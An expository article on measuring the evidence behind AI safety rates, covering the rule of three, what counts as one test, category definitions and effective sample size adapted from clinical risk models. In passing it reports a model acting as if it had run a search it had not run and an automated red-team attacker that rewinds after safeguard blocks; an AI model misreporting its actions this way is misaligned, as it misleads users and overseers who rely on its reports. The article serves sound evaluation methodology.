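# Effective sample size of audit coverage: how much evidence stands behind a safety rate for each kind of request

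## What a safety rate for one category does and does not tell you

AI companies and outside auditors test the safety of AI systems by collecting and grading transcripts, each of which records one exchange or task between a real or simulated user and the system. A person or another AI model decides whether the system broke a stated standard. The auditor sorts the transcripts into categories by type of request and reports a safety rate for each category. For example, a rate of "99.8% safe on medication questions" means a failure rate of 0.2%. Effective sample size measures how much evidence supports such a rate. It is the number of independent, randomly drawn transcripts that would give the same precision as the audit's actual data, and it can be far smaller than the number of transcripts the auditor graded.

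These rates appear in system cards, the safety documents that AI developers publish alongside new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a harmless-response rate of 99.30% (± 0.34%) for single risky requests about suicide and self-harm, sent to the model without any standing instructions. The rate for the same kind of request in the company's consumer app is 100%, with no margin given. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, lists one rate per category to three decimal places, including 0.933 for self-harm intent.

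A safety rate does not show how many comparable transcripts support it. One failure in 500 medication transcripts gives 99.8%, and so do 20 failures in 10,000. If the transcripts were independent random draws, the smaller audit could rule out failure rates above roughly 0.95% at 95% confidence, and the larger one could rule out rates above roughly 0.29%. Readers often cannot tell how many transcripts are behind a rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by frontier developers, in which only one result came with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

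### Sample, population and upper bound

The transcripts in an audit are a sample. Users care about the target population, which is all the requests, at their real frequencies, that the claimed rate should describe. For medication questions, that might be every such question the assistant receives in a year. The population has a true failure rate, which nobody observes. A second auditor who drew a new sample from the same population would get a slightly different rate by chance. Statisticians call the chance difference between a sample's rate and the population's true rate sampling error.

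The standard way to report how large that error might be is a confidence interval, a range computed from the sample by a procedure with a known success rate. Across many repeated audits, 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. For safety, usually only the bad end of the range matters, so the auditor can report a one-sided upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the data at the stated confidence. The 95% is the success rate of the procedure, not the probability that this system's failure rate lies below this bound. Calculating that probability would also require an estimate of how likely different failure rates were before the audit began.

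The usual "plus or minus" margin is a poor guide at the very high safety rates that developers report. The textbook formula for the margin on a rate p from n independent trials is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). When the sample contains no failures, p(1 − p) is zero, so the margin is zero however many transcripts the auditor graded. Near 100%, the formula can also give a range that extends past 100%, because it puts the same margin on both sides of the rate. Anthropic's card, for example, gives a child-safety rate of 99.90% (± 0.15%), which puts the upper end at 100.05%. Perfect scores are common in safety testing, and they need a different calculation.

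### The rule of three

Suppose the true failure rate is p and the auditor grades n independent transcripts. Each one comes out safe with probability 1 − p, so all n come out safe with probability (1 − p)^n. Take n = 60. A system that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 60 tests in about 55% of audits, so a clean result does little to rule that system out. At a 5% failure rate the chance of a clean result is 4.6%, and at 10% it is about 0.2%. Somewhere just under 5% lies the failure rate at which a clean result would happen exactly one time in twenty. That is the 95% upper bound, and it comes from solving

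(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 60 clean transcripts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for n above 30, though even at n = 20 it gives 15% against an exact 14%. Bounds from different documents are directly comparable only if they use the same convention. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail, which replaces the 3 with about 3.7 and raises the bound for 60 clean transcripts to 6.0%.

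Eypasch and colleagues wrote for surgeons, who had begun to report series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. They took published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vessel injury and computed the bound for each. The bounds ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations, depending on the number of patients in the series. Eypasch and colleagues also warned that a higher bound from a smaller series reflects the shortage of patients and is not evidence that the operation was more dangerous there, a warning that matters just as much for audits.

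The same arithmetic applies to AI tests. Kaur computes that finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, and finding none in 2,100 lowers it to 0.14%. If a system fails once in a thousand requests, a test of 520 independent prompts has a 59% chance of finding nothing. A clean result is still evidence against higher failure rates, since at a true rate of 1%, the chance that all 520 prompts would come out clean is only 0.5%. Halving the bound takes twice as many transcripts, so strong guarantees are hard to get for small categories.

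An upper bound is not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates this with two dyes that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new dye has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the new dye's risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one, although nothing in the data suggests that the new dye is worse. With a prior distribution (a description of what someone believed before seeing the data) centred on the old dye's risk, the paper's 95% upper limit falls to 0.11%.

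They also show how a cautious input can produce an incautious answer. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at about 2% when they used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, and about 5% when they used their own estimate of that rate. This is a serious objection to using the bound in further calculations, such as the expected number of harmful replies per month. It carries less weight when the question is what an audit has established. The old dye had a long public record, while a developer's prior confidence in its own system is usually what the audit is supposed to test.

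The derivation also assumes that the outcomes are independent, which is needed to multiply 1 − p by itself n times, and that the transcripts are random draws from the target population, which is needed for p to be the failure rate that users face. Published benchmarks are often deliberately unrepresentative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests built around conversations where the company's existing models still gave less than ideal responses, and warns readers not to take the error rates as typical of real traffic. In discussing alignment tests, the card adds that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. More transcripts of the same kind would reduce the sampling error, but the rate would still be for the wrong population.

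### Uncertainty as a count

Statisticians use "effective sample size" for several quantities that express uncertainty as a number of independent observations, which most people find easier to judge than a variance. In surveys that sample whole groups, such as all the pupils in a few schools, people in the same group tend to resemble one another, so 1,000 pupils may provide only as much information as a few hundred picked independently. In weighted samples, where some respondents represent many more people than others do, the estimate depends heavily on those respondents and the effective sample size drops. In simulation chains, the computer produces each random draw by modifying the last one, so ten thousand successive draws contain less information than ten thousand independent ones. In Bayesian statistics, effective sample size measures the strength of a prior. Winkler and colleagues' prior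 for the new dye is equivalent to having already seen 28 patients. Most recently, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, applied the idea to single predictions by asking how many similar patients a model's estimate of one patient's risk is effectively based on. They fitted models to records of 23,034 people with heart attacks and found that this number differed substantially from patient to patient, even though the models performed about equally well overall.

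Anthropic's card reports that Claude Fable 5.1, without standing instructions, behaved appropriately in 60% (± 14%) of longer simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. If that margin comes from the textbook formula at 95% confidence, it corresponds to about 47 independent conversations. The 99.30% (± 0.34%) for single requests corresponds to about 2,300, so the evidence behind two rates in the same category may differ about fiftyfold. In the consumer app, the earlier model Claude Fable 5 scored 100% on the long conversations, again with no margin reported. If a model made no errors in 47 independent conversations, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 6%.

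This back-calculation gives the effective sample size only if the margin of error accounts for related conversations. If whoever computed the margin treated those conversations as independent, working backwards returns the nominal sample size, which is the number of transcripts graded, regardless of how much they overlap. Finding the effective sample size then requires knowing where the transcripts came from.

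### An invented audit

This example uses an invented audit with numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. An auditor grades 2,160 transcripts from one AI assistant in three categories and finds no failures.

| Category | Transcripts | Where they came from | Upper bound if all were independent random draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medication questions | 1,200 | Ten from each of 120 written scenarios | 0.25% |
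| Self-harm | 60 | Random draw from real traffic, one per user | 4.9% |
| Agents using tools | 900 | Six adaptive testing campaigns | 0.33% |
| All together | 2,160 | | 0.14% |

The last row shows no failures in 2,160 transcripts, which puts the overall failure rate below 0.14% with 95% confidence. Applying that bound to self-harm alone would be a serious mistake, because only one in 36 of the transcripts is about self-harm. An assistant that failed in 4.9% of self-harm exchanges and never failed anywhere else would have an overall failure rate of 0.135% on this mix of requests, just inside the pooled bound. The 2,100 clean transcripts from the other two categories can't rule out such an assistant unless we assume that self-harm failures are about as rare as the others. Drug-safety analysts face the same problem with side effects that no trial participant has had. They can apply the rule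 of three separately to subgroups such as age bands and each sex, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

Splitting the table by category fixes the pooling problem. For self-harm, the resulting number is weak evidence because it rests on only 60 transcripts, but it needs little further adjustment. The auditor drew those transcripts at random from real use, one per user, which is close to what the rule of three assumes.

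The medication bound looks about twenty times stronger and the agent bound about fifteen times stronger, but neither difference is justified yet. A scenario is a template or starting instruction from which the auditor produces several transcripts. This is a normal way to build a test; Anthropic's suite on influence operations, for example, has ten conversations for each of sixteen scenarios. But ten conversations that begin with the same worried parent asking about the same painkiller may well succeed or fail together. If they always did, the 1,200 medication transcripts would contain only 120 separate results. People also wrote the scenarios, so the mix may not resemble what users ask.

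The agent transcripts are harder to weigh as evidence. In an adaptive campaign, the tester chooses each attempt based on what happened in the last one. One of Anthropic's automated attackers, for example, can make up to 400 calls to the model under test, finds out when a safeguard has blocked it, and can rewind to an earlier point to try something else. Such attempts are neither independent nor random draws from ordinary use. A skilled attacker's failure to break the system might be stronger evidence of safety than a routine request that went well, or it might show only that one line of attack does not work. The 0.33% figure does not account for these differences.

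The auditor's task is to replace each of the figures 1,200, 60 and 900 with the number of independent random transcripts that would provide the same amount of evidence about that category. Where the data cannot support a number, the auditor should leave the entry blank.

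## Decide what counts as one test and which transcripts are comparable

Before anyone sees the results, the auditor has to define what a failure is, what counts as one test, which requests the rate describes, and the boundaries between categories. Every later number depends on these choices, and an auditor who makes them afterwards can end up fitting them to the failures. For this reason, Kaur recommends that developers register their categories and decision rules in advance.

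### What counts as a failure

A small change in what counts as a failure can move a rate by several percentage points. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 scripted conversations about medication. In each one, a user with a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they plan to treat themselves, asks for drug advice and follows up twice. A grading model labelled every reply safe, leaky or unsafe. Leaky replies disclosed relevant facts about a medicine without recommending it or helping the user to get it. Of the 4,000 conversations, 71.6% contained an unsafe reply. The figure rises to 78.7% if leaky replies also count as failures.

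In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, which complied fully in 5.9% of its responses and partly in another 10.9%. Its failure rate is 5.9% if the auditor counts only full compliance as failure, and 16.8% if partial compliance counts too.

A strict standard has a clear advantage when an audit finds no failures. If no reply was even leaky, then none was unsafe, so the upper bound on the failure rate under the strict standard also holds under the lenient one, but not vice versa. Kaur adds that a stricter grader finds a higher failure rate, which can make it practical to test a category where failures are very rare. However, a strict standard is harder to apply consistently. Two physicians labelled 1,200 of the replies for Jamil and Schmitt, and 69 of their 94 disagreements involved the leaky label.

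### Response, prompt, conversation or user

The trial unit is whatever the auditor counts as one test, which can be a response, a prompt, a conversation, a user or, in an adaptive attack, the whole campaign. In the medication conversations, 26.4% of first replies were unsafe, 47.5% of all 12,000 replies were unsafe, and 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. All three rates are correct, and a safety report could give any of them if it stated the unit.

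The response is the natural unit for a claim about what users receive, and the rate of unsafe responses does not depend on how often the auditor repeats each prompt. Models generate text partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get an unsafe one the next time. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sent 5,694 prompts to another small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, five times each, and then 150 times each in a separate run. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. The share of prompts that fail is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor reports how many times each prompt was sent.

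The response rate alone does not determine the prompt rate either. If every response failed independently with probability 7.5%, 32% of prompts (1 − 0.925^5) would fail at least once in five tries. The observed share was 13.5%, because the failures were concentrated in certain prompts.

Conversations and users are better units for harms that build up. OpenAI notes that signs of self-harm or of danger to others can be "subtle, spread across messages", and a grader who sees one reply at a time can miss them. Rates per conversation or per user also depend on exposure, since a model has more chances to fail in a long conversation than in a short one, and over a year of use than over a week. The unit also changes how common a topic looks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week show explicit signs of possible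 suicidal planning or intent, while 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The definition for messages is looser, so using the same definition for both would probably widen the gap.

An auditor can sample five responses per prompt and report a rate per response, even if responses to the same prompt aren't independent, as long as the margin of error is calculated from the variation between prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports one set of rates from 670 responses with intervals based on only 52 prompts, and discloses the mismatch. Those intervals are roughly three and a half times as wide as 670 independent responses would give, which errs on the side of caution.

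### Four flagged prompts in the Claude 2 model card

What a reader can conclude from Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2 depends on what counts as one test. Kaur recounts that Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts, and four of its responses scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt counts as one test, that is 4 failures in 328, or 1.2%. The exact two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, and the one-sided upper bound is about 2.8%.

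But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the scoring covered 1,640 responses. A claim about the responses users receive needs the number of harmful ones among the 1,640, which the card does not give. Dividing 4 by 1,640 yields 0.24%, but that would be right only if each flagged prompt had produced exactly one harmful response, and the card notes that one of them disrupted the model about half the time. If a single harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the total could be as high as 20, or 1.2% of responses. If the flag depended on an average over the five, unflagged prompts could also have produced harmful responses, and the total could exceed 20. Kaur concludes that the rate per response cannot be recovered.

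### Which requests, and when

Every rate describes some population, whether or not the auditor names it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) defines its population unusually precisely. The paper, from OpenAI, forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by taking real ChatGPT conversations, cutting each one off after a user's message and having the new model write the next reply. The conversations come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The data excludes temporary chats, OpenAI's own employees, enterprise accounts, outside software that calls the model, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. A safety rate for medication requests based on this data would therefore miss every conversation in which a user uploaded a photo of a prescription.

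Their denominator also differs from the one in a category's safety rate. They found that GPT-5 produced 5.6 self-harm failures per 100,000 replies *of all kinds*. If one reply in 1,000 concerned self-harm (an invented figure), the failure rate within the category would be 5.6%, a thousand times the published rate.

The definition of the population also needs a date range. A long window gives more transcripts and evens out seasonal swings, but a short, recent one better reflects what users will ask next. Williams and colleagues used a long window and later suspected that recent data would have worked better. In a typical category, the failure rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the models' standing instructions complicate that comparison.

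Old requests can still be useful for auditing ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed public conversations from two to three years earlier through current models and predicted real failure rates to within roughly a factor of three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for six categories that mostly concern agents, which carry out tasks with tools, so auditors of agents can rely much less on old requests.

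A new model version is a bigger problem, because it changes the system under test even if users ask the same things. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, Williams and colleagues measured a rise in hateful replies from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000, while self-harm failures stayed at about 5.5. An auditor who reused the GPT-5 transcripts would have had roughly the right rate for self-harm but a rate for hate that was too low by a factor of about three, and could not have told from those transcripts alone which rate still held. GPT-5.1 also introduced a new kind of failure, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The safe default is to count only transcripts from the version named in the claim, with the same standing instructions, and to treat transcripts from earlier versions as related evidence whose weight has to be justified.

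### Where the categories come from

Auditors can take their categories from a written policy or from the traffic itself. OpenAI's written guides, for example, describe each kind of sensitive conversation and what good and bad replies look like. With written categories, two auditors who have different data can use the same definitions, and they can include kinds of requests that nobody has made yet. But written categories cover only the harms that someone thought to write down.

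*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that builds categories from conversations instead of starting with a policy. A model summarises each conversation, software groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model then names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics at the top to thousands of narrow ones at the bottom. This shows what people ask, including things no policy anticipated. To protect privacy, though, Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, which could easily include rare but serious requests. For a safety claim, it seems better to take the definitions from a policy and use Clio's groups to look for what the policy missed.

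Written categories also change, and OpenAI warns that measurements made after its guides change may not be comparable with earlier ones. It also reports that some messages fall into more than one category. An auditor needs a rule for these overlaps, or the category counts will add up to more than the number of transcripts.

### Broad and narrow categories

A parent's question about a child's painkiller overdose is a medication question, a question about a child and an overdose question, and the assistant may have a different failure rate on each. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which rate applies the reference class problem. Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* describes the standard answer, which comes from Hans Reichenbach, as using the most specific class for which one has a warranted and reasonably precise frequency. But a more specific category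 usually has fewer transcripts, even though they are more alike, so its failure rate is harder to estimate precisely.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the 1,200 clean medication transcripts in the invented audit divide as follows, with every overdose question filed under overdoses whatever the patient's age.

| Claim about | Scenarios | Transcripts | Upper bound if all were independent random draws |
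| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All medication questions | 120 | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| Adult doses | 84 | 840 | 0.36% |
| Child doses | 24 | 240 | 1.2% |
| Overdoses | 12 | 120 | 2.5% |
| Overdoses in children (part of the row above) | 2 | 20 | 14% |

The assistant's behaviour is the same in every row, but only 20 transcripts from two scenarios are relevant to the parent in the example. If an assistant failed 10% of questions about child overdoses and no other questions, it would still pass all 1,200 transcripts about one time in eight.

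An assistant that did well on children and well on overdoses may not do well on both together, because a child's overdose may call for knowledge that isn't tested in either larger group. According to Thorn, the common view since Reichenbach is that rates for two overlapping classes support no inference about the overlap. Thorn argues against that view, but the possible difference in required knowledge still gives an auditor reason for caution when using results from the two larger groups to fill the gap.

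Splitting a category makes most sense where there is some reason to expect different behaviour within it. Larsen's study counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of 20 responses to it got the same label. By that measure, 89% of 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. A single figure for "harmful requests" would hide that difference, although with only 15 tested, up to 18% of self-harm requests could be unstable. The invented audit keeps medication as one category because its claim is about medication questions in general, and it reports the mix of 70% adult, 20% child and 10% overdose questions beside the rate.

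### Requests in the wrong category

Real traffic arrives without labels and has to be sorted. Larsen sorted prompts by keyword, and 292 of the 876 matched no specific category. Sorting with a language model works better. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew, and it put 94% in the right broad category. That figure is an average over all topics, so accuracy on a rare topic could still be very poor.

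Suppose that out of 100,000 requests, 10,000 are about medication and 100 are about self-harm. A sorter finds 90 of the 100 self-harm requests but wrongly puts 2% of the medication requests, or 200, in the same category. Only 31% of the 290 requests in the category are then about self-harm. If the assistant failed 10% of the real self-harm requests and none of the others, the category's failure rate would be 9 in 290, or 3.1%. If an auditor drew 60 transcripts from the category and found them all safe, only about 19 would be about self-harm, so the upper bound on the self-harm failure rate would be about 15% instead of 4.9%. OpenAI makes the same point about its own detection of sensitive conversations, comparing it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

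Reading the sample solves most of this. In the invented audit, the auditor reads all 60 self-harm transcripts and confirms that each one belongs, so the count stays at 60. But this doesn't find the requests that the sorter missed, which may well be the ones where the user only hinted. In the example above, missed requests make up about one in 10,000 of the remaining traffic, so finding even a few would mean reading tens of thousands of transcripts. The audit therefore supports a claim only about self-harm requests that the sorter can recognise.

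### How a wrong choice shows in a published rate

Arithmetic sometimes reveals mixed units. With 328 prompts and one verdict per prompt, the highest possible safety rates are 100%, 99.70% and 99.39%. A developer who reported "99.76% safe on 328 prompts" must have used another denominator. Four unsafe verdicts out of 1,640, or five verdicts per prompt, would give that rate. Category counts that add up to more than the total suggest that the definitions overlap. A sudden change in one category's share of traffic when a new edition of the policy appears suggests that the category's definition changed, rather than what users asked for.

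Comparisons between rates need the same check. Anthropic reports a test of Claude Sonnet 5.5's honesty in which another model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. The share of sessions flagged in such a test will usually be higher than another developer's share of single replies flagged, even if the two models behave identically.

Sorting errors are harder for outsiders to spot because the totals still match. "No failures in 60 self-harm transcripts" reads the same whether all 60 were about self-harm or only 19 were.

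## Effective sample size for a prediction, and what happens when it is applied to an audit

A doctor using a risk calculator has the same difficulty as an auditor with narrow categories, because few past patients match the current patient on age, blood pressure and medical history all at once. Developers therefore fit a statistical model to thousands of records and use it to estimate the risk for one combination of features, even if it is rare in the records. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, proposed a way to calculate how many similar patients would give an equally precise estimate.

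### One variance divided by another

Suppose the model predicts that a patient has a 10% risk of dying within 30 days. If the developers had collected a different sample from the same population, the model would have predicted a slightly different risk for this patient, perhaps 8% or 13%. The prediction variance is the variance of the patient's predicted risk across such samples.

Now suppose that the developers had no model, but found n* patients with exactly the same recorded features, waited 30 days and took the share who died. That share would also vary by chance. A single yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the share has variance p(1 − p)/n*. Thomassen and colleagues choose the n* that makes the two variances equal:

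n* = p(1 − p) / Var(p̂),

where p̂ is the predicted risk. The effective sample size is therefore the outcome variance divided by the prediction variance. If the 10% prediction has a standard error (the square root of its variance) of 3 percentage points, n* is 0.09/0.0009, or 100 patients. A standard error of 6 points would cut it to 25.

For a given predicted risk, n* contains the same information as the standard error, but Thomassen and colleagues hope people will find it easier to use. They cite research suggesting that confidence intervals do little to change how patients see a risk and may worry them.

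### Linear regression and leverage

The calculation is simplest in linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of features and assumes that every outcome has the same random variance, σ². Let X be a table of the records with one row per patient and one column per feature, and let x be the new patient's row. Standard theory gives the prediction variance as σ² × x(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵀ. Dividing σ² by this cancels the σ², leaving

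n* = 1 / (x(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵀ).

For a patient already in the records, the denominator is the patient's leverage, which MathWorld's *Leverage* describes as a measure of how unusual someone's features are compared with everyone else's. The leverages add up to the number of columns, so each extra feature reduces the average evidence per prediction. Course notes from Dalhousie University show that leverage is at least 1/n in any model with a constant term, where n is the total number of patients, so n* cannot exceed n in such a linear model.

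Thomassen and colleagues applied this method to 1,214 people with heart attacks, 28 of whom arrived at hospital in shock. In a linear model of age and shock, n* for the patients in shock ranged from 25.2 to 28.0. The model uses one slope for age in both groups, so the leverage of a patient in shock is 1/28 plus a term that grows with the square of the distance from the average age of the 28. A patient of exactly that age has an n* of 28, and one about 24 years older or younger has the lowest value, 25.2. The other 1,186 patients help to estimate the slope but provide no information about how much more dangerous a heart attack is with shock than without it.

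Leaving shock out of the model would make n* much larger. By the same formula, a linear model of age alone gives a patient ten years older than average an n* of about 660, whether or not the patient is in shock. But the prediction would be worse, because shock is a strong predictor of death. Thomassen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A high n* therefore does not by itself mean that a prediction is good.

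### Yes-or-no outcomes

A linear model can predict risks below 0% or above 100%, so statisticians usually use logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. It applies the weighted sum to the log odds, η = ln(p/(1 − p)). A small change in η changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much, so Var(p̂) ≈ Var(η̂) × (p(1 − p))². Putting this into the definition gives

n* ≈ 1 / (Var(η̂) × p(1 − p)).

The outcomes now matter as well as the features, because they determine the predicted risk. In the logistic model of age and shock, n* for the 28 patients in shock ranged from 22.1 to 55.7. The upper value is about twice the number of those patients. n* can exceed the number of patients because it rises as the predicted risk approaches 0% or 100%, which is a serious problem for audits.

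### Models without a formula

Many machine-learning models have no formula for the prediction variance. In their 2025 paper, Thomassen and colleagues estimate it with a bootstrap, which means refitting the model to many artificial datasets and measuring how much its predictions vary:

1. Fit the model to the real records.
2. Generate an artificial outcome for every patient, with the model's predicted risk as the probability of death.
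3. Refit the model to the artificial outcomes and note the risk it predicts for the new patient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times and compute the variance of the noted risks.
5. Divide p̂(1 − p̂) by that variance.

This is the parametric bootstrap. A non-parametric version replaces step 2 with drawing patients from the real records at random, with replacement. Developers can save the refitted models and supply them alongside the main one, so a hospital can compute n* for a new patient without access to anyone else's records. An auditor could do the same to publish n* without releasing transcripts.

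They tested the method on simulated outcomes, for which they knew the true n*. For logistic regression on 23,034 patients, the bootstrap was unbiased and agreed with the formula. They then tested five kinds of model on a smaller set of 2,812 patients. The non-parametric bootstrap was close to the truth for logistic regression and for an elastic net, a form of logistic regression that pulls the weights towards zero. Its values were somewhat too high for XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, and much too high for a random forest, which averages many separate trees. They were too low for a neural network. The parametric bootstrap was more accurate for all five, with only minor deviations for the last three. These results probably make the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because they tuned each model's settings once and then held them fixed. With 200 refits, the estimated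 variance, and therefore n*, also varies by chance by about 10% either way.

They then fitted all five models to the 23,034 patients and computed n* for each patient with the parametric bootstrap.

| Model | Lowest n* | Median n* | Highest n* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 2,532 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net | 59 | 1,930 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost | 3 | 353 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 2 | 193 | 942 |
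| Random forest | 1 | 4 | 1,643 |

On 17,796 patients from other countries, the models were almost equally good at telling who would die. For every model, the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived was 82% or 83%. But a ranking score over thousands of patients can hide large errors in individual predictions. With an n* of 4, a predicted risk of 7%, the overall death rate, has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

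The data were the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the models. In the talk *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions*, Steyerberg (2026), a co-author of both papers, explains that more complicated models need larger samples. An audit that reports n* without naming the model behind it therefore omits essential information. Even when the models are named, it is debatable whether values from different models can be compared, according to the 2023 paper.

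### Requests in place of patients

When the method is applied to an audit, transcripts replace patients, failures replace deaths, and properties of the request replace patients' features. The simplest model has one column per category, containing 1 for transcripts in that category and 0 for the rest. Notes from Lancaster University set out this model and show that XᵀX is then diagonal. Its diagonal entries are the category counts, so for a request in a category with n_c transcripts, x(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵀ is 1/n_c and n* is n_c.

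For the invented audit, the effective sample sizes are 1,200 for medication, 60 for self-harm and 900 for agents, the same numbers the auditor started with. Logistic regression gives the same sizes as long as a category has at least one failure and one safe transcript. The variance of the log odds is then 1/(n_c × p(1 − p)), and the p(1 − p) cancels.

The method becomes more useful when categories share features. The 1,200 medication transcripts consist of 840 on adult doses, 240 on child doses, 100 on adult overdoses and 20 on child overdoses. Suppose a linear model has a constant, a column for children and a column for overdoses. It can estimate the failure rate for child overdoses directly from the 20 transcripts. It can also take the rate for child doses, add the rate for adult overdoses and subtract the rate for adult doses. If every outcome has the same variance, this indirect estimate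 is as precise as

1 / (1/240 + 1/100 + 1/840) ≈ 65 transcripts.

The fitted model combines the two estimates, so n* for a child overdose is 20 + 65 = 85.

Counting those extra 65 transcripts assumes that the effects of "child" and "overdose" are additive. If they are not, the 65 transcripts provide much less evidence. Adding a column for the combination removes the assumption, and n* drops back to 20. Partial pooling, which lets the data influence how much the estimate for one category relies on the others, can give results in between.

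*A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) works through a medical case with the same structure, a planned study of foot ulcers in people with diabetes. The study uses three warning signs: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation. About 2% of people have all three signs, or roughly ten in a study of 453. The assumed model gives such a person a 49% risk, with an expected 95% interval from 28% to 70%. That interval corresponds to an n* of about 20, twice the number of people with all three signs, because people with one or two signs also contribute information to the estimate.

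They also show that the variance of the predicted log odds equals a constant for each combination of features divided by the total sample size. Doubling the sample therefore doubles n* for every combination, common or rare. To make every interval at most 10 percentage points wide, the study would need 9,126 people, mostly because of the small group with all three signs. In an audit, collecting more random traffic is likewise an inefficient way to learn about a rare category.

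### Failure rates close to zero

The heart attack data had a death rate of 7%. Failure rates in safety audits are often far lower, and at such low rates the logistic n* behaves strangely.

One invented patient has predicted log odds of −3 (a risk of 4.7%), with a standard error of 0.3 on the log odds. A second has predicted log odds of −8 (a risk of 0.034%), with a standard error of 0.8. The second prediction is much less certain in relative terms, since the upper end of its 95% interval is almost five times the estimate, compared with less than twice for the first. Yet the formula gives an n* of about 250 for the first patient and about 4,700 for the second.

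This happens because the formula measures uncertainty in percentage points. An error from 0.03% to 0.16% is tiny on that scale, although it multiplies the risk by five. As the features become more extreme, the predicted risk shrinks exponentially while the variance of the log odds grows only with the square of the distance, so n* rises without limit. A logistic model fitted to 23,034 patients could therefore give one of them an n* of 63,125. Values of n* above the total number of patients appeared only at extremely low predicted risks. The formula and the simulated true values also produced them, so they are not a bootstrap error.

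The 2023 paper calls it counterintuitive that extreme extrapolation can produce a huge effective sample size, but partly defends the result. If the risk keeps falling as a feature becomes more extreme, and the model is correct, confidence in a risk near zero is justified. Decades of medicine may support that assumption for blood pressure or age, but whether an AI system's failures disappear as requests look more harmless is something an audit should find out. A logistic model with "how dangerous the request looks" as a feature could give the mildest requests an effective sample size larger than the number of transcripts the auditor graded.

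Multiplying n* by the predicted risk gives a more cautious measure, the expected number of deaths among the n* patients, which is about 12 for the first patient and 1.6 for the second. Steyerberg notes that when an outcome is rare, the effective sample size depends mainly on the number of cases with that outcome. An auditor who uses the logistic formula at low failure rates should also report the expected number of failures, since 4,700 transcripts with one or two expected failures are not enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of two.

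### Categories with no failures

In the invented audit, the auditor found no failures, so the estimated failure rate p, the outcome variance p(1 − p) and the estimated prediction variance are all zero. The ratio of the two variances is therefore 0/0 both for a category with 60 clean transcripts and for one with 1,200, even though the rule of three gives upper bounds of 4.9% and 0.25% on their failure rates.

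The bootstrap does not work either. If the fitted risk is zero, every artificial transcript is safe and every refitted model predicts zero, so the variance across refits is zero. Drawing from the real transcripts with replacement also cannot produce a failure.

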